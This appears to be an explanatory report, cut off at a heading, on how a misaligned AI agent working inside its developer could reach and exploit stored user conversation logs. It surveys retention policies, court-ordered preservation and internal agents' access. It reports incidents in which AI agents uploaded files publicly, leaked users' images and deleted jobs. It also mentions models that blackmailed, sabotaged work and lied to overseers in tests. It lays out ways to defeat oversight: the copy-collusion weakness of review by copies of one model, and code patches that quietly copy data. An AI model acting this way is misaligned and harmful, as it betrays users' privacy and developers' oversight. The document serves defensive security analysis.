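# Conversation logs as an asset a misaligned AI agent inside its developer could exploit

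## Internal AI agents and the conversations their developers store

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that answer users' messages. The companies behind them ordinarily keep a copy of each exchange, for a time that depends on the product and the contract. A conversation log is that copy together with its metadata (the account, the time, the device). The same companies also use AI systems internally to write code, query data and run experiments. An internally deployed agent is an AI system that does such work through software tools, with some autonomy. Having both in one organization raises the security question of whether an agent that came to pursue aims its developer never gave it could read the stored conversations, and what it would gain from them.

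AI developers handle many conversations and run many internal agents. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, there would be more than 60 billion a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. These figures come from two different companies and don't show how many agents at either one can access conversation logs.

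Internal deployment here covers any model that a developer puts to work on its own systems, released or not. The usual definition is slightly narrower. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". That best fits an unreleased model, but Claude is on public sale and also works inside Anthropic. The paper also notes that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get, which is the point that matters most for the logs.

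### Misalignment, and three things that resemble it

An agent is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developer did not intend and would reject. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. Honest error, manipulation by an outsider and misuse by an employee can also harm stored conversations. Distinguishing the four causes matters because a control that works well against one may do nothing against another.

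TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes an example of honest error found by the security vendor NordLayer. An engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a file that held an access token and also production passwords. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it collected every environment variable on the computer instead. This behavior doesn't require a hidden aim, and the assistant eventually recognized the leak, admitted it and advised replacing the exposed credentials (the passwords, tokens and keys that prove an identity to a system). Keeping secrets out of files that agents read would have prevented most of the damage.

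An outsider can manipulate an agent by planting text in a web page or document, which the agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. The natural remedy is to keep agents that read untrusted material away from sensitive data, or to stop them from sending it out. An employee can misuse an agent more simply, for example by having it look up an ex-partner's chats. To prevent this, the developer has to limit what the employee may read and record who asked for what.

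A misaligned agent could misuse stored conversations without help from an outsider or a malicious employee. It may also have a reason to hide its actions, so its own account of its work is poor evidence, and a clean record on ordinary tasks doesn't rule out misalignment. The controls have to work even when the agent is trying to get around them, which is a much harder standard than preventing the coding assistant's mistakes would require.

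Misalignment is not always easy to distinguish from cutting corners. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that had to complete a workbook using only local files. They struggled to share files, so one of them uploaded the files to the public internet and passed around a link. OpenAI reported this as misalignment, but on the strict definition it is a marginal case, since the agent seems to have been pursuing its assigned goal by means it wasn't allowed to use. The distinction would matter little to anyone whose private messages were in such a file, but it matters to whoever designs the controls, because an agent that merely cuts corners has no particular reason to hide what it did.

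### How far the comparison with human insiders goes

Insider risk is the risk of harm from a person or system that already has authorized access. Pistillo and colleagues, who work mostly at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, divide it into two elements: the insider has legitimate access to something valuable and takes an action that does damage. They argue that AI models now satisfy both elements and that the resulting risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk human staff pose. The official US definition they rely on includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so insider risk covers a coding assistant's accidental damage as well as harm from misalignment.

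Their memo is about government agencies and contractors, but its reasoning applies almost unchanged to an AI developer. An agent with permission to query a database doesn't need to break into it. The evidence on damaging actions is weaker than the evidence on access. In research settings, models have used blackmail, sabotaged work, secretly tried to access restricted tools and lied to the people overseeing them. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such behavior in adversarial tests doesn't mean models will behave the same way in deployment.

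The comparison with human insiders seems to fail in one respect that the memo doesn't address. Organizations guard against them partly by relying on differences between people. Suppose one employee in a hundred would abuse a certain kind of access, and two employees must approve each use of it. If their dispositions are independent, both will be untrustworthy in one pair out of ten thousand. But if the approvers are two copies of a model that has a one in a hundred chance of being untrustworthy, the chance that both are untrustworthy stays close to one in a hundred, because copies share the same disposition. Adding more copies barely lowers it. Relying on a colleague to notice and report something odd has the same weakness if that colleague is another copy.

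Copies of the same agent don't behave identically when they have different instructions and material, and a disposition that surfaces in one task may never surface in another. Their similarity also helps the developer in some ways. A fault that a test exposes in one copy is probably present in all of them, and the developer can withdraw them all at once, whereas dismissing one disloyal employee reveals little about the rest of the staff. However, agents make so many decisions that even rare behavior can recur often. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. At that rate, something an agent does in one decision out of ten million would happen about a hundred times a month.

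### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Stored chats contain information that even a sufficiently capable agent could not work out for itself. Such an agent could solve most of the problems users bring to an assistant, but much of what people type consists of facts such as a password, an affair or an unannounced merger. Logic and general knowledge can't establish these facts, so an agent has to observe them or learn them from somebody who did.

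The password is the clearest case. A string of 16 characters, each chosen at random from the 62 letters and digits, has 62^16 possible values, or about 5 × 10^28. All of them are equally likely, so better reasoning doesn't help anyone guess the right one. Affairs and mergers are less clear-cut, since a shrewd analyst with public data might put the chance that a given company gets bought this year at 30%. But an estimate is a poor basis for blackmail, because a blackmailer's hold over someone comes from the name, date or message that proves the secret.

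Stored conversations should become more valuable to an agent as it becomes more capable, because a better reasoner learns more from each observation. It can connect a remark about a canceled holiday with a question about tax residence and predict a resignation, where a weaker reasoner would find nothing notable in either message.

The logs are not necessary for this kind of harm, since a capable agent with internet access might instead read someone's email, search leaked databases or simply ask. But the logs are already inside the organization where the agent works, in plain language, written by people who thought they were speaking in private. People can also disclose secrets without deciding to. In the NordLayer case, passwords reached an outside AI service as a side effect of routine software work. Much of this material loses its value over time, as when a password is changed or a merger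 is announced, though knowledge of an affair may stay valuable for years.

### One conversation and the whole store

Although the assistant took part in every conversation, the model handles each one separately, and what it reads while answering one user doesn't pass to the copies answering everyone else. Developers later train models on some conversations, which may leave traces in a model, but a database query returns the text itself. A misaligned assistant confined to one conversation could work only with what that user had told it, and only for as long as the user kept talking.

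An agent that can search all of a developer's stored conversations can start from a person or a company and look for whatever anyone has written about them. The target does not have to be a user, because people write to assistants about their spouses, patients, employers and clients. The agent can also combine messages from different users to learn things that no single user revealed. For example, a banker might ask for help with the tone of a letter, and an engineer at another firm might ask how to combine two payroll systems. Neither has disclosed a merger, but someone who reads both messages may well infer one.

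Developers already use this wider view for ordinary purposes. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) points out that only AI providers see directly what people do with their tools. Anthropic's *Economic Index* draws on a large fraction of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude, and finds that 77% of those uses involve automation, compared with about 50% among users of the Claude.ai website. Neither a customer nor a copy of Claude in a single conversation could have computed these figures. They are aggregates that expose nobody, but they show that a developer can answer questions by analyzing its pooled conversations.

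### The chain of conditions

For the threat to be real, a misaligned agent has to exist in the first place, and then five further things have to hold:

1. The logs exist. The developer kept the conversations, or something made from them, and has not yet deleted them.
2. The agent can reach them, either because its permissions allow it or because it gets past a limit.
3. It can find what matters among billions of exchanges, nearly all of which are worthless to it.
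4. It can use what it finds, for instance to open an account or put pressure on a person.
5. Nobody stops it in time. Catching the agent afterward may not be enough, since nobody can recall a secret once it is out.

Reliably breaking any one of the five links in this chain is enough to prevent the harm. If each link had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about 3% of the time. But multiplying separate guesses like this will understate the danger from the most capable agents, because an agent skilled enough to pick out the one useful conversation is probably also skilled enough to exploit it and to avoid notice.

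Some of the links may also hold during normal work. An agent whose job is to debug the chat product, or to study how people use it, might routinely read and search conversations with full permission. If that agent is misaligned, only the last two links still have to hold for the harm to occur. In this sense, the problem is closer to insider risk than to hacking.

### Whether it has happened

No published report up to December 2026 appears to describe a misaligned internal agent exploiting users' conversations. The nearest known event is a leak that OpenAI disclosed on September 25, 2026. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had posted the images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. The agents had the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on user data from which it has removed names, contact details and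 metadata, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem* calls this the first publicly known case in which the company's trouble with its agents involved ChatGPT user data. The leak met two conditions for exploitation, since OpenAI held user material and its agents could reach it. Neither PetaPixel nor Reuters describes an agent choosing images for what they revealed or using them against anyone.

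The lack of a worse case is only modestly reassuring. Seetharaman and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents took problematic actions that the company missed for months, and that outside researchers uncovered many of the incidents. Outsiders had a chance of finding those because the agents had touched outside websites. An agent that reads a database inside its own developer would leave traces mainly in the developer's records, which outsiders generally can't see. The developers are also still searching. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that leading AI companies were probing tens of thousands of security incidents. The companies largely decide for themselves what to publish about their findings. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a voluntary scheme. According to The Indian Express, senior safety and alignment leaders at the company decide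 under this scheme whether a reported incident needs further investigation.

However, OpenAI did disclose the image leak, which reflected badly on it, and developers continued to disclose embarrassing episodes through the autumn. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes those Anthropic disclosed in October, which involved fake identities meant to get malware approved and a false tip to a police website. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 13 incident report about agents that attempted exploits on Epoch's own website. If agents were abusing stored conversations often and clumsily, some sign of it would probably have surfaced by now, though a rare or careful case could easily have gone unseen.

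## Which conversations developers keep, where and for how long

An agent can exploit only the conversations its developer still holds. OpenAI and Anthropic probably still hold most of theirs, because both save ordinary consumer chats unless the user deletes them. They may also keep several copies of a message, each with its own retention period (how long the company keeps a record before deleting it), and some copies may remain after the user deletes the chat.

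### The path of one message

A user's message goes first to the servers that run the model, which make some short-lived copies. OpenAI describes two kinds in the documentation for its API, the interface through which businesses connect their own software to its models. The machine that processes a prompt may store its intermediate calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating the work if the same text comes back. A job running in the background leaves its response on disk for about 10 minutes. Consumer apps probably work similarly, though that is an inference. An agent would get little from these copies, since they soon disappear and the stored calculations aren't readable text.

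The lasting copy of a ChatGPT conversation is in the user's account, where she needs it to continue the conversation later. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat stays there until she deletes it, even if she archives it. When she deletes it, it disappears from her view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. A bank statement she uploaded may survive, because ChatGPT can save a file separately from the chat that used it. A conversation log can also contain private material that the user never typed. If she connects another app to ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps whatever the conversation drew from that app for as long as the conversation remains in her account, even after she disconnects the app.

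Developers keep some conversations so that their safety staff can check them for abuse. OpenAI says it keeps separate abuse-monitoring logs for API traffic, by default for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless). OpenAI may also keep a copy of a "temporary" ChatGPT conversation, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

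Anthropic keeps consumer chats much longer if its automated systems flag them as violations. *How long do you store my data?* gives up to two years for the text of a flagged chat and up to seven years for the classifier's scores. The longer period depends on the automated flag, so it could presumably also apply to a chat flagged by mistake. A request for help with a letter to a lawyer is unlikely to be flagged. But flagged chats are likely to involve violence, crime and desperation unusually often, which would make them more damaging than the same amount of ordinary chat history.

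Much less is public about analytics. A company that runs a chat product wants to know which features people use, what they ask about and where the product fails. Software companies usually copy events into a data warehouse, with one row per message or session and columns for things like language, country and topic. AI developers presumably do the same, but nobody outside them knows exactly which columns they fill. Anthropic says it may anonymize or de-identify personal data for research or statistics and then keep it for longer. It also has a tool, Anthropic Insights, that has run outside researchers' questions over conversation data (later sections cover tools that return only aggregates).

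Derived data includes the tables, summaries, labels, search indexes and training sets made from conversation logs. A row that links an account to the topic "divorce" reveals something private even if it contains none of the message's text. A developer can also keep labels after deleting the text they describe, as Anthropic may do with its classifier scores.

If a user clicks the thumbs-down button on a response, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. Engineers want such records because they show where the model goes wrong. Developers also pay people to judge responses. Anthropic describes a training stage in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and human reviewers compare them for quality, safety and accuracy. Some of those prompts may come from real chats, but this is unclear from the description. Copies of conversations can also leave the developer's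 systems. OpenAI, for example, shares some content with outside service providers under confidentiality terms.

If her settings allow it, the chat next goes into the training set. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 change from using chats only when a person had switched training on to using them unless the person switches it off. Anthropic extended retention to five years for people who allow training, and it keeps those chats in de-identified form. If she deletes one, Anthropic won't use it to train future models, but it stays in any training run already under way and in models already trained. OpenAI's 30-day deletion doesn't cover chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. De-identification removes names and contact details, but a story about a particular lawyer and a particular bank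 may still point to one person, a problem called re-identification.

Conversation data may also remain in backups, which operations staff need to recover from failures. OpenAI says its backups may hold a deleted Library file (a file saved separately from its chat) for up to 30 additional days. We can safely infer from the size of the service that other conversation data is backed up too. A backup is less convenient for an agent than a live database because somebody usually has to restore it before anyone can search it.

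Neither company has published the full path a message takes through its systems, so outsiders can't tell how many logging stores (the databases, file stores and data warehouses that hold conversation logs or copies of them) a typical message reaches. An agent needs only one readable copy, and it can choose the least protected one. Guarding the main chat database therefore doesn't protect the conversations if an analyst's extract of the same text sits in a folder that half the company can open.

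### Current retention terms

The table lists the two companies' main terms in 2026. The business terms come from OpenAI's API documentation, OpenAI's listing on the workplace messaging service Slack, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* Under a zero-retention contract, the developer agrees not to keep a business customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing the request.

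| Kind of data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Consumer chats used for training | De-identified copies are exempt from the 30-day deletion | De-identified, up to 5 years |
| Flagged content | Longer than 30 days where security or the law requires it | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
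| API traffic | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days; longer for some features that the customer controls |
| Business workspaces | The customer's administrators set the period, with a 90-day minimum | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Zero-retention contracts | No prompts or responses, with exceptions for suspected child abuse images and for some customers and models | No prompts or responses, except 30 days for the most capable models unless the customer has an exemption |

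Both companies may keep data for longer than 30 days to comply with the law or deal with abuse. ConductAtlas' *Post-Deletion Data Retention*, a third-party record of changes to company policies, lists fraud prevention, security, financial record-keeping and policy violations among OpenAI's reasons for keeping data that a user has deleted. Some of these reasons are easy to justify, but together they mean that the 30-day limit is usual and not guaranteed for any particular chat. Even where the limit applies, the store contains the latest month of conversations on any given day.

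### Zero retention in 2026

Zero-retention contracts offer the strongest protection against a misaligned agent exploiting conversation logs, because no agent can read text that the developer never stored. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew that protection for its most capable models, then began restoring it in a different form.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a requirement on June 9 to keep prompts and outputs from what it calls Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for organizations with zero-retention arrangements. The class includes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.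 Each version looks unremarkable alone, so a system that discards each request after checking it can't detect the pattern.

Anthropic discussed the decision again in its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its own models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic predicts that the rule will be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt the business if competitors don't follow. The report also gives a second, more ordinary reason for the rule, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist. Attackers sometimes steal a customer's account or access key and turn the model against that customer's own systems. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across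 many requests over time.

Those are good reasons for keeping logs, and they apply to misbehaving models as well as to malicious customers. Anthropic lists "autonomous misbehavior" among the dangers of more capable models. But the rule also created a month-long record for customers who had arranged to leave none. These tend to be banks, hospitals and law firms, whose prompts are probably worth more to an agent than the average chat. Some of these new logs are outside Anthropic's systems, because Amazon or Google holds them when a customer uses the model through its cloud.

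OpenAI took the opposite position on August 19, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. In this system, automated software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and reports only the type and severity of a problem. The conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer holds. Anthropic then announced a similar plan in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic says customers will be able to keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, and their own staff will review the flags. It planned a phased introduction in the fall and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

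Both designs would remove a large central store of business conversations from the developer's ordinary systems, but some of the developer's software could still read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that an assurance that employees can't see the data leaves open whether the company's systems can, and that scanning software has to decrypt text to read it. Keeping employees out removes most of the danger from a human insider. But an internally deployed agent works through software, so the danger it poses depends largely on who or what can change the scanner or act under its identity.

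OpenAI's commitment is also less absolute than its August announcement suggested. In its current API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after written notice. In one version, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes human review unless the law requires it. In another, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if it considers that reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. These terms are narrower than Anthropic's June rule because they apply customer by customer, but they still allow OpenAI to store conversations from customers whose contracts originally promised zero retention.

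### How a court suspended deletion

A court can also stop a developer from deleting conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and OpenAI says the newspaper wanted chat logs to look for people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. In May 2025, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the federal court in Manhattan issued a preservation order requiring OpenAI to keep and set apart, as potential evidence, all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

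The order overrode the 30-day promise for users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for API customers without a zero-retention contract, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered chats that users had deliberately deleted. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, and OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers with zero retention. OpenAI put the material in a separate system and says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open it.

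That separation should make the preserved data harder for an agent to reach than the ordinary chat history. The data may also be more sensitive. People presumably delete what they least want anyone else to read, so conversations that would otherwise have been deleted could contain more secrets on average than a random sample, though that is a guess about how people behave.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI could resume normal deletion of new data but had to keep what it had already set aside, apart from requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to several dozen websites that the news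 organizations had named. In October 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it would continue to store data from April to September of that year, and neither it nor the court gave an end date. A chat that an American deleted in June 2025 could therefore still be stored a year later.

The 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to produce for the plaintiffs predate the preservation order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that they were a random sample of chats from December 2022 to November 2024, and that business and API customers were not affected. OpenAI's ordinary retention had therefore kept every chat in the sample for at least five months before the order, and the oldest for more than two years.

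Accounts of how the parties arrived at 20 million differ. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which is openly partisan, that the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The Decoder (2025) reports that the original request was for 120 million, and that OpenAI offered 20 million instead and said anonymizing them would take about 12 weeks. That is roughly 240,000 conversations a day, far too many for people to read carefully, so software must have done most of the anonymizing. Some identifying details have probably slipped through.

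OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the transcripts were irrelevant to the case. It wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the material. OpenAI says it complied after removing or masking personal information, and that it gave the plaintiffs access under controls meant to stop them copying or printing irrelevant material.

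The demands grew in March 2026, when Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. OpenAI's account of the lawsuit lists an August ruling that dismissed some claims, an October ruling on a disputed study and, at the end of October, briefs from outside supporters on whether training on published work is fair use.

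Like OpenAI, Anthropic has handed over chats in litigation. It says it agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations. Such legal demands can make developers keep conversations longer. They also create new copies, because somebody has to extract the sample, clean it and place it where the other side's lawyers can inspect it.

### Conversations of staff and contractors

Like its customers, a developer's own employees regularly talk to its models. Anthropic says that every employee uses Claude Enterprise, the version it sells to large organizations. That includes legal and finance staff and the people who study the safety of its models. Anthropic also says it protects its own research with the same practices it offers customers. If staff accounts follow the standard business terms, employees' chats remain in the product until somebody deletes them.

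Employees also use unreleased models. SiliconANGLE reports that one, called Model 2, is "heavily used" inside Anthropic to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Conversations with it presumably contain source code, unpublished results and plans. They would be a tiny fraction of the company's stored text, but possibly the most valuable to a misaligned agent, because they come from the people who test the agent, watch it and can shut it down.

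Records of staff use have gaps. According to rud.is, the August Risk Report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Not logging a conversation keeps a misaligned agent from stealing it from the logs, but also prevents investigators from reviewing it after an incident.

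Contractors are the other neglected source. Developers hire them through outside vendors to converse with models and rate the answers. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, or around 2,700 each, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which takes its figures from the same Risk Report. The total is more than six times the number of conversations in the New York Times sample, though an exchange may be only part of a conversation.

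Anthropic disclosed the figure because of a safety failure. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and had also stopped the system from recording which messages the classifiers would have flagged. The transcripts survived, so when Anthropic discovered the problem, it ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that a person had sent during those 11 months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure. Anthropic therefore still had 11 months of contractor conversations, along with some from its employees.

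Contractors write what they are assigned, so a typical transcript probably reveals less about its writer's life than a private chat does. But ratings show which answers Anthropic's training rewards, and the transcripts of testers who try to provoke bad behavior show what those testers look for. A misaligned agent that wanted to appear well behaved could learn a lot from both. Anthropic's published retention terms cover its consumer and commercial products and don't mention the contractor platforms, so there is no public limit on how long those transcripts are kept.

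## The access internal agents are given

Whether an agent can read a stored conversation depends largely on the identity it works under. A language model only produces text, so when it writes a database query, the software around it sends the query and returns the result. The database checks the permissions of the identity behind the request in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the query.

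Agents get data in three main ways. With pass-through access, an agent has the same permissions as the employee using it. With a service account, it uses an account that belongs to a program and has its own permissions. In a pipeline (a chain of automated steps that moves and transforms data), other programs fetch the text and pass it to the agent, which may have no database permissions.

### What puts a logging store within reach

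With pass-through access, an agent can read a logging store if the employee it works for can. An investigator who handles abuse reports may need to read chats, so her agent could read them too. A recruiter presumably can't read them, so his agent can't either. This arrangement is easy to set up and explain because the developer doesn't have to write any new permissions. But employees often have more access than they use. Someone may have permission to open a thousand tables but only have time to open ten, while an agent working for her could look through all thousand in an afternoon.

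An agent can also keep borrowed access after a request ends. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from Nudge Security, a vendor that tracks AI tools inside its customers' organizations. Agents that employees build in those organizations often run on a standing key or grant from their creator, and their access may stay the same when that person changes roles. Strict pass-through access is more limited because the agent has only the requester's rights, and only during the request.

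A service account can read a logging store if somebody gave it that permission, perhaps as part of a larger group of tables. Its access isn't limited to what one employee's job requires. Engineers have a reason to grant broad permissions, because these have to cover every task the program might face, including those that come up overnight. But a dedicated account could also give an agent fewer rights than any employee has. An agent that only restarts failed jobs, for example, doesn't need to read any table. A separate identity also makes the records clearer. Help Net Security notes that when an agent uses an employee's credentials, the logs show the employee, and it is hard to tell which of the two did what.

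In a pipeline, the agent's access depends on what the designers feed into its step. Anthropic based the first report of its Economic Index on millions of anonymized Claude.ai conversations, far too many to sort by hand. The model that checked Anthropic's contractor transcripts likewise read text that someone had selected for it. An agent in this position can't choose a person to look up, but it sees every conversation that passes through its step.

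Training is also a data pipeline, and it gave OpenAI's agents the private images they leaked. As far as the public reports show, the agents didn't need permission to query any store of conversations, so limits on database queries would have done little to prevent that leak.

### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI has described in unusual detail an internal agent that answers employees' questions about the company's data (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*). Employees can reach it through Slack, a web page, their code editors, the company's internal version of ChatGPT, or the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A typical question is how many ChatGPT Pro users there are in Italy, according to *How OpenAI Built Their Self-Service AI Data Agent for 3,500+ Employees*, a case study by OpenMetadata, which makes the data catalog the agent relies on.

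Finding the right table is the hard part. Many tables look alike but count different things, and OpenMetadata gives the example of an AI agent that put the number of ChatGPT users at about 5 million when the true figure was 800 million. OpenAI's data agent draws on six layers of context to avoid such mistakes:

1. Table usage: column names, data types, the links between tables, and queries that people have run before.
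2. Human annotations: descriptions by the people who know each table, including its known flaws.
3. Codex enrichment: notes that Codex makes by reading the code that builds a table, which show what the table really contains.
4. Institutional knowledge: Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages about launches, failures and internal codenames.
5. Memory: corrections from earlier sessions, saved for one user or for the whole company.
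6. Runtime context: live queries to the data warehouse, for when the other layers are missing or out of date.

OpenAI's data agent converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for table descriptions with similar numbers. It adds relevant documents and memories. The model then writes a database query, checks the result and tries again if something looks wrong. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026) reports that the team cut the agent's tools from around 40 to around 13 because overlapping tools made it less accurate. Having fewer tools probably also gives a misaligned agent fewer ways to do harm.

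The first three layers only describe tables. They could still help a misaligned agent, since together they show where the company keeps everything and what each table is good for. To get actual rows, the agent has to run a live query, and the pass-through rule lets an employee query only the tables she already has permission to read. If she lacks permission, the agent tells her so or uses another dataset that she is allowed to see. Emma Tang, who leads the team behind the agent, told VentureBeat that the agent always uses the employee's personal token. It can write only to a temporary test area that the team wipes periodically.

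OpenAI also checks permissions in places other than the tables. A past query can reveal a secret even without its result, for example if it searches for all of one named account's activity. OpenMetadata says OpenAI therefore removes important identifiers from the query history. Restricted content stays hidden when an employee shares a session with a colleague. These precautions are sensible, but the descriptions come from OpenAI's staff and a supplier, and no outsider has published a test of them. The agent can search the web, so a session that reads internal tables has at least one way to send text outside the company.

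The amount of data behind the agent has grown quickly. In January 2026, Xu and colleagues put it at over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. By May it was 1,500 petabytes in 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo. The volume grew about two and a half times, while the number of datasets rose by less than a third. OpenAI may have counted some tables twice while it held copies with two cloud providers during a move, which would explain part of the increase, but this is a guess.

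Nobody who has described the platform publicly has said whether those datasets include raw conversations. The published examples concern users, revenue and the speed of the product. Some tables cover ChatGPT traffic, and some contain encrypted user IDs, which suggests records about individual accounts but not necessarily their messages. The platform's size doesn't settle the question either, because conversations would add too little to the total to notice. At 10 kilobytes of text each, sixty billion conversations, roughly a year's worth for ChatGPT, would take up 0.6 petabytes, a thousandth of what the platform held in January.

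OpenAI's researchers have another large data store. *How OpenAI Built a Research Data Platform on Snowflake*, Chenghong M.'s AI-assisted notes on a June 2026 talk by OpenAI staff, reports that more than 70% of the store's data comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The records include prompts, conversations and the model's written reasoning, and models now make a growing share of the queries to the store. It is unclear whether any of the prompts came from real users, but a few may have, since OpenAI trains on some consumer chats.

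### Agents that maintain the platform

Beyond answering individual employees' questions, OpenAI's agents also help run the data platform itself. According to ByteByteGo, when the platform was running out of capacity at one cloud provider, the team moved 90,000 tables and 600 petabytes of data to another in about two months. Codex generated and helped test the small code changes needed to point hundreds of thousands of workloads (programs that read and write the tables) to the new cloud. A separate system ordered the moves to account for dependencies between tables and kept the two copies of the data consistent during the migration.

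A release agent built on Codex is even more independent. OpenAI keeps its own modified versions of more than a dozen open-source programs, including Spark, which processes large datasets. The agent tests each new patch, diagnoses failures, deploys the patch and tells the team what it did. It had been running for three to four months without human involvement and, by the team's account, without an incident. Codex also repairs broken pipelines and dashboards for other staff. An engineer approves those fixes, but she handles around a hundred a day, which leaves less than five minutes for each.

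Maintenance can need broader access than analysis because any part of a system might break. A program that copies the whole platform to a new cloud needs access to every table, including ones that almost no employee may open, while an analyst asking about Italian subscribers needs only a few. Marq AI Wiki's *The Infrastructure Nightmare Nobody Is Talking About*, a set of secondhand notes on OpenAI's data infrastructure, lists logs, monitoring tools, machines and quota systems that an agent may need to access at the same time to debug Spark. The notes also describe an agent that found and patched a bug while an employee slept, so that his export of training data could finish overnight.

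None of this shows that OpenAI's maintenance agents could read the contents of the tables. An agent that edits a workload's code needs access to that code, but the workload can run under its own identity without passing the tables' rows through the agent. A program can also copy encrypted files without decrypting them.

But an agent that is allowed to change code may be able to read data indirectly. Spark processes the contents of tables. Anyone who could put a new version of it into production without review could in principle make it copy out some of those contents, and tests of whether the patch works wouldn't necessarily reveal the copying. So the developer has to consider both what the agent can read and what its code will be able to read when it runs.

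Outside the platform team, product managers and sales staff at OpenAI also use Codex to write and submit code that runs on internal systems, Every reports. Tang told ByteByteGo that users now ship code to the platform faster than her team can review it.

### Why a usage chart dropped

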